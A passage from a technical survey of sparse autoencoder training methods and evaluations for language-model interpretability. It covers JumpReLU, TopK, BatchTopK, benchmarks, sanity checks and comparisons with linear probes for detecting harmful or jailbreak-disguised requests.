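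Gating also still uses an L1 penalty to train the selection of latents. In the earlier example where three latents had a lower L1 penalty than the correct two, a gate trained with this loss could make the same mistake. The original Gated SAE also needed resampling to avoid dead latents, although weighting the penalty by the norms of the decoder columns later removed that need.

### JumpReLU and a target for L0

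JumpReLU SAEs use a threshold θᵢ directly, without a second reconstruction. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, and the straight-through estimator described earlier trains the thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, each with about 131,000 latents, at three depths in Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently had a lower reconstruction error than Gated SAEs, and its error was as low as TopK's or slightly lower. Randomly chosen latents from all three types were about equally interpretable in both human ratings and automated tests.

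JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 79 latents, but 70 of them would supply at least seven of the active latents on an average token. A random sample of the dictionary would almost never include one, so it is a poor measure of how interpretable the active latents on a typical token are.

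The linear penalty on L0 is also awkward to use. A researcher who wants 50 active latents has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and pick the one that comes closest. In *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner reports that L0 barely moved until about a billion tokens into training, regardless of the penalty, and that the method never worked on a toy model.

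McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replace the linear penalty with the quadratic one that the JumpReLU CLT in the previous section used, where T is the target L0:

λ(2/T)(‖f‖₀ − T)²

The slope at twice the target reportedly roughly matches the linear penalty's, but the formula gives a slope of 4λ there and λ at 1.25T. The penalty is weak near the target, which is why L0 settled above the target in that CLT.

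As printed, the formula also applies to each input separately. Averaged over inputs, the penalty is the squared distance between the average L0 and the target, plus the variance of L0. The variance term discourages the SAE from using more latents on complicated inputs than on simple ones. Applying the penalty to the average L0 of a batch would avoid this.

A second addition penalizes the frequent latents. A latent's frequency is its contribution to L0, averaged over a batch, so the penalty can use the same artificial gradient. With a strong enough penalty on high frequencies, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that less frequent latents are slightly easier to interpret. These results don't settle whether the penalty makes the dictionary more accurate, because it could split a common feature into several rarer latents.

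### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty altogether. Their encoder is

f = TopK(E(x − b))

and the loss is the squared error plus AuxK. TopK reconstructed better than ReLU with L1 at the same L0, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

TopK also made the latents' behaviour easier to predict. Gao and colleagues used an automated method to describe latents in GPT-2 small as simple patterns of tokens. These descriptions covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's firings for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision. TopK removes many of the weak, spurious activations that such descriptions miss.

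Fixing k is a strong assumption, because the SAE must then use as many latents on a simple input as on a complicated one. A badly chosen k can also make it mix features. The L1 coefficient λ needs less careful tuning. On toy data, L1 SAEs tend to find the correct L0 at any reasonable λ, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*.

TopK SAEs also overfit to k. If a researcher allows more active latents after training, the reconstruction error falls slightly at first and then becomes much worse. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by adding one-eighth of the loss with 4k active latents to the loss with k, though this slightly raised the error at k.

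*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a batch of n inputs instead of to each input, keeping the nk largest activations in the batch. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations of 9, 8, 7 and 1 on the first and 3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 8 on the first and 3 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8 and 7 on the first and only 3 on the second. If the decoder columns are at right angles and the pre-activations are the correct strengths, the total squared error is 50.2 with TopK and 1.45 with BatchTopK.

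Trained SAEs vary the number of active latents from token to token. In one example, the number ranged from one to more than 80, with very few active on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

After training, Bussmann and colleagues use one fixed threshold for the whole dictionary, which they set by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch across batches. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. A shared threshold may be a poor fit if some features are naturally weaker than others.

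In GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had a lower error than both TopK and JumpReLU at every k, and it also preserved the model's predictions better. In Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every k, but JumpReLU preserved the predictions better at k = 32 and k = 64. The comparison may underrate JumpReLU, because all of these SAEs were trained on one billion tokens, about when the practitioner's JumpReLU SAEs were only starting to respond to the penalty. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the BatchTopK latents, but expected them to resemble TopK's.

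### What the laboratories use

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) brought the tanh penalty back, this time with JumpReLU latents. The loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λₚ Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

with λ between about 10 and 20 and λₚ = 0.000003. A latent that contributes a vector of length 0.5 already incurs 96% of the maximum penalty, so for most active latents this is close to a count. But unlike a count, tanh has a slope for weak latents, so the penalty trains the encoder as well as the thresholds.

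The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, is meant to prevent dead latents. The printed formula uses fᵢ, which is zero whenever the latent is off, so the term can only lower an inactive latent's threshold or shorten its column. The name suggests that the formula should contain the pre-activation zᵢ instead. In that case the term would slowly raise the pre-activation of every latent that is off, whether or not firing on that input would reduce the error. A dead latent could then start to fire and receive ordinary gradients.

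Anthropic also sets each latent's initial bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. In a dictionary of a million latents, each is initially active on about 1% of inputs. The bias cancels any constant offset in the data, so the offset doesn't cause latents to die, even if the data isn't centred. The coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value over all of training.

The practitioner who struggled with the original JumpReLU found this version as easy to train as an L1 SAE, and L0 responded to the penalty as expected. One likely reason is that the straight-through estimator provides a gradient over a wider window. McDougall and colleagues scale activation vectors to a typical length of 1 and use a window of 0.001, while Anthropic scales n-dimensional vectors to a length of √n and uses a window of 2. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, Anthropic's window is equivalent to 0.031 on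 McDougall and colleagues' scale, or 31 times as wide, so many more inputs contribute to each threshold's gradient.

In the same practitioner's tests on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using 16 latents did better with this JumpReLU than with BatchTopK when L0 was high. But Anthropic published no benchmarks for the recipe, had not extensively tested its individual parts, and did not say whether the frequently active latents that tanh produced in 2024 had returned.

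Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all of them use JumpReLU with the quadratic penalty and the frequency penalty. Most of the single-layer SAEs have a target L0 of 10 or 100. McDougall and colleagues also use a version of the Matryoshka loss, because earlier work found that it reduces absorption. After ordinary training, they fine-tune a few SAEs on both reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions, so that the latents capture what the model uses.

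Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page promotes Matryoshka training as a way to find more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether it resolves feature splitting.

No single recipe is standard in 2026. The most detailed public recipes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use JumpReLU, but with different penalties. Outside those labs, BatchTopK was the usual choice in 2025, and several of the 2026 crosscoder studies discussed earlier also use it. L1 now appears mainly as a baseline and in older dictionaries that researchers still study.

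### Why the other faults remain

Shrinkage disappears when the penalty doesn't change with a latent's activation at full strength. The other faults arise because most latents are exactly zero on any given input, which all these methods are designed to achieve.

Gradient masking affects any latent at zero, whichever activation rule set it to zero. TopK can make the problem worse because a latent must be among the k largest, as well as positive, to stay active. AuxK and better initialisation compensate for this, but both are separate additions to TopK rather than consequences of removing L1.

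Replacing L1 can strengthen the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example with a general and a specific feature, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by 29% when both features are present, but it halves an L0 penalty, which counts active latents. With TopK and k = 1, the faithful dictionary can't reconstruct both features at once, while the dictionary with absorption reconstructs them without error. In experiments, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

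A low reconstruction error at a given L0 can be misleading. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which could have a latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent but reveal nothing about the structure of the network.

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment measured the effect, though sometimes in only one kind of model. "Argued" means the claim follows from the formula or developers report it without published measurements. The dead-latent figures for JumpReLU and BatchTopK come from the CLT experiments of Zhuo and colleagues.

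| Method | Shrinkage | Masked gradient | Dead latents | Absorption | Control of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Present (shown) | Present (argued) | Present, more at high λ (shown) | Present (shown) | Indirect, through λ (shown) |
| ReLU with tanh | Small for strong latents (argued) | Present (argued) | Unknown | Expected (argued) | Indirect, through A and B (argued) |
| ReLU with p-annealing | Much reduced (shown) | Present (argued) | Unknown | Expected (argued) | Indirect, through λ (argued) |
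| Gated SAE | Almost none on average (shown) | Present (argued) | Present in the original version without resampling (argued) | Expected (argued) | Indirect, through λ (argued) |
| JumpReLU with linear L0 penalty | None (argued) | Present; only thresholds learn near the cutoff (argued) | Unknown | Present (shown) | Indirect and slow to respond (argued) |
| JumpReLU with quadratic L0 penalty | None (argued) | Present; only thresholds learn near the cutoff (argued) | 41% in a CLT (shown) | Reduced if combined with Matryoshka training (argued) | Approximate; 26% above target in a CLT (shown) |
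| JumpReLU with tanh and pre-act loss | Small for strong latents (argued) | Partly relieved (argued) | Reduced (argued) | Expected (argued) | Indirect, but responds to λ (shown) |
| TopK | None on average (shown) | Present (argued) | Up to 90% without remedies, 7% in the largest SAE with them (shown) | Present (shown) | Exact on every input (argued) |
| BatchTopK | None (argued) | Present (argued) | 3% in a CLT with AuxK (shown) | Expected (argued) | Exact average in training (argued); fell at inference in a CLT (shown) |

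## How much do these faults matter when the dictionaries are used?

Most replacements for L1 reconstruct better at the same L0. But researchers want dictionaries for other purposes, such as finding out what a model represents, detecting a property of its input or changing its behaviour. A better loss only weakly predicts success at any of these. Some of the SAEs with the lowest error have poor features, and simple methods that need no dictionary often do the practical tasks at least as well.

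### Benchmarks

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, scores SAEs on tasks as well as on reconstruction. It has eight kinds of measurement and covers more than 200 SAEs, according to Bal. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from one or a few latents. Other tests measure how well a language model can explain the latents, whether editing latents changes one fact about a city without changing others, and whether removing latents eliminates a model's knowledge of a topic.

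Gains in reconstruction did not reliably carry over to these tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points to two designs whose reconstruction and SAEBench scores differ most clearly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but do well on SAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs, which replace the encoder with k steps of a greedy search similar to orthogonal matching pursuit, do the opposite.

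SAEBench scores also vary a good deal between training runs, so detecting a small improvement takes many runs, which requires a lot of compute for language models. Nobody knows a language model's true features either, so an SAE's latents can't be compared with them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built artificial data on a larger scale than earlier toy experiments, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies, and siblings are never active together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

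Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true directions and detected the true features best. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but did badly on both measures of feature quality. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used fewer dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, the other SAEs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more and its features got worse. A more powerful encoder can evidently lower reconstruction error by fitting the interference between features, which is a reason to be cautious about closing the amortisation gap.

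In one setting, where the strength of each feature varied widely between inputs, the L1 SAEs' directions were surprisingly the closest to the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can't explain this result.

At an L0 of 15, less than half the true number of active features, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents, despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect. Matryoshka SAEs had fewer dead latents, but still some, when the dead latents in each nested part were trained to reconstruct that part's own residual. Matching pursuit SAEs had no dead latents, and dead latents weren't a problem in L1 SAEs as long as λ rose gradually.

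The best average F1 score any SAE achieved in detecting the true features was about 0.88, against 0.974 for linear probes trained with the true labels. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most frequent features, which aren't necessarily the ones the latents matched.

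### Random directions as a baseline

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, an SAE that can't learn them should fail it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 latents and three kinds of handicapped SAE:

- a frozen decoder, whose columns keep their random starting directions
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose columns may move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions
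- a frozen encoder, in which only the thresholds and the decoder can learn

The closest of these baselines came near to the fully trained SAEs on all four measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

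The soft-frozen decoder accounts for most of this agreement, and it is much less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A decoder column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that direction. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about the real features.

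The fully frozen baselines did clearly worse on explained variance and fact editing. With about 160 active latents, freezing the decoder cut explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, and freezing the encoder cut it to 0.60. Scores for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. In sparse probing, however, one SAE with a frozen decoder equalled the trained one at 0.70, and one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that training found the concept.

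Automated explanations are a doubtful measure too. About 30% of the latents with frozen random encoders had explanations that were over 70% accurate. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that training SAEs and explaining their latents in the usual way seemed to work as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, takes this as a sign that automated explanations are still bad, rather than that SAEs are. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

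An average over randomly chosen latents also gives almost no weight to the few very frequent latents that JumpReLU and TopK produce. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommend reporting a second average that weights each latent's score by how often it fires.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover the true features in artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had the right number of latents and target L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder column. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

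These data are unusually crowded. Sparse recovery of 20 active features out of 3,200 needs about 102 dimensions by the estimate Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, ignoring constant factors, and the data have 100. By the same estimate, SynthSAEBench needs about 210 dimensions and has 768. But TopK succeeded, which shows that the directions could be learned, so crowding alone can't explain why the other three failed.

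When Korznikov and colleagues made some features thousands of times rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other SAEs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was still about 71%, which is possible because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences in these data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct typical inputs fairly well while missing most of the features, which matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare and dangerous one.

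### Does the matching latent do anything?

A latent may never fire for a true feature even when its decoder column points exactly along that feature. Bal checked for this in July 2026 using the shrinkage test's toy model, which represents 22 features. For each feature, Bal found the decoder column with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, presented 500 inputs containing only that feature, set the matching latent to zero and measured how the toy model's output changed.

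In a good TopK SAE with k = 4, removing the matching latent had no effect for two of the 22 features. In a degraded one with k = 13, it had no effect for 17. In all of these cases, this was because the latent had never fired.

The abstract misleadingly describes the 17 as features that passed the usual threshold for recovery, a cosine of 0.90. Only about 11% of features passed it in SAEs with these settings, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed the threshold in the degraded SAE, and three of their latents never fired. In the good SAE, 22 features passed, and again two of their latents never fired. Bal attributes the different counts to the new procedure, but a rise from 11% to 82% recovery is far outside the spread of the original runs, so something else may have changed too.

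In the retrained SAEs, every latent that never fired for its matched feature failed to do so because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. In one such pair, a latent fired every time the first feature was present, and its column had a cosine of −0.9997 with the second. Because Bal ignored the cosine's sign, this latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both features, but a ReLU latent can't fire for a feature that makes its pre-activation negative. A signed cosine would have rejected the match with the second feature. The test also uses only the best match, so it would miss another latent that detected the second feature with a slightly lower cosine.

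A researcher could still use this latent's column to steer the model towards the second feature, which the latent can't detect. Adding a negative multiple of the column raised that feature's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

These percentages are weak evidence about large models, whose features nobody can list. Bal ran a similar test of 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Even at a lower threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching column, and one of the seven latents never fired. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of matched latents that never fire runs from 0.4% to 58%. Whatever the model's size, checking that a latent fires when a concept is present takes very little computation, and researchers should do it before relying on the latent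 to detect that concept.

### Competing with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported the best-known negative result. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected that a classifier using only a few SAE latents would avoid learning accidental patterns in the training examples, and so would generalize better to new kinds of request than a linear probe on the whole activation vector.

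Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE latents. It scored over 0.999 on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

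The latents failed to capture some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.04–0.05 on the new data. A small reconstruction error can evidently contain information that a particular task needs.

They suggest two possible causes. The SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor detector. They are also no longer sure that a perfect SAE should beat a probe, because the SAE would represent accidental patterns as faithfully as real ones.

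Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simple baselines on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and reached similar conclusions. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of that work, SAE probes beat the baselines only when the labels were badly corrupted, or perhaps when there was little data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

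Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority after these results. By December, Nanda (2025) was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for methods that researchers can test on safety-related tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Google DeepMind still worked on dictionaries, and released Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

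SAEs have been more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation. They removed such clues before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as a standard dataset's labels, because so many of those labels were wrong.

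Kantamneni and colleagues were also able to find such problems without an SAE, for example by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. Smith and colleagues list other promising uses, including auditing models, suggesting hypotheses about labelled text and removing concepts from image generators. Finding chat-specific latents with BatchTopK, as Minder and colleagues did, is another such use, because nobody had to specify those concepts beforehand.

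It is less safe to read all the latents active on a token as a list of the concepts present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that adding adjectives to a noun switched off a substantial share of the latents that had been active on it. They had reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents and leave the shovel latents on. The loss is not necessarily a fault in the SAE, because the model itself may represent a noun differently after an adjective. In any case, a TopK SAE has to drop some latents to add others, since only k can be active.

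### Is sparse reconstruction the right objective?

Researchers draw two conclusions from this record. Some think the objective is basically sound and that better training and architectures will fix most of its faults. The TopK result on artificial data is good evidence for this view. TopK and BatchTopK minimise the same squared error with the same average number of active latents. BatchTopK should have had the advantage because the number of features varied between inputs, yet only TopK found the true dictionary, so the difference must come from training. Dead latents also support this view, since many of them disappear when researchers centre the data.

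Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also blame architectures and training. Every feature in their data is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' failures there can't come from a false assumption about how networks represent features. But they acknowledge that mixing features lowers squared error when a dictionary is too narrow, and theirs had one latent for every four features. In that case the fault is in the objective, and a better optimiser would only mix features more reliably. Absorption is also a fault of the objective. Matryoshka SAEs, the most successful repair in their tests, work by changing the loss.

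Smith and colleagues take a position in between. They doubt that SAEs, transcoders or crosscoders will transform interpretability soon, but find it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. They want less work on the sparsity-reconstruction trade-off and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice.

The other conclusion is that sparse reconstruction is the wrong target. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, object that the loss describes one layer's activations and ignores the computations that produce and use them. They argue that this is why SAEs trained from different random seeds find different features, and that better training won't fix it. Their alternative treats the layers as steps in time and looks for a set of quantities whose values at each layer are a linear transformation of their values at the layer before. The eigenvalues of that transformation,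 which measure how strongly its basic patterns grow or fade from layer to layer, do not depend on the coordinates a researcher chooses.

Dhor and Chen's evidence is mixed. Adding a term for this property to the SAE loss made the eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data 41% closer at the same sparsity. But the patterns they found were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting which interventions would affect GPT-2's behaviour on a standard test. Their criterion also classified two copies of one architecture as different when they were trained from different seeds. They conclude that what can be identified reliably in a network is not the same as what people can interpret.

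End-to-end losses are a smaller change, training a dictionary to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. Suppose an activation vector varies along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. If the dictionary has room for one direction, squared error favours the first, while an end-to-end loss favours the second. An end-to-end loss could therefore help retain the information that Smith and colleagues' reconstructions lost. It would not remove absorption, because dictionaries with and without absorption can preserve the predictions equally well, and training would still favour the one with the lower sparsity penalty.

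Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations, so its parts are pieces of the computation itself. The cross-layer transcoder skipped the toy network's second layer, but parameter decomposition would have to account for the weights of the neuron in that layer.

Some researchers would rather build networks that don't need a separate dictionary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only the eight strongest active on each token. Automated explanations of its neurons were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. On 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its answer, and the median was 12. However, the model needed eight times as many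 neurons per layer as the ordinary one. It is also very small, and the approach can't be used to explain networks that already exist.

The sparse model also let the researchers test the older methods against known parts. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the model's MLPs, with the right number of latents and the right k. On average, the decoder column that best matched a neuron's true output direction had a cosine with it of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder had an advantage because it has almost the same form as the MLP and could in principle have copied it exactly. Still, both methods minimised squared error with eight active latents. The transcoder did better because it was trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. This supports the complaint that SAEs don't account for what the network computes, but it also shows that sparse reconstruction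 can account for some of it.
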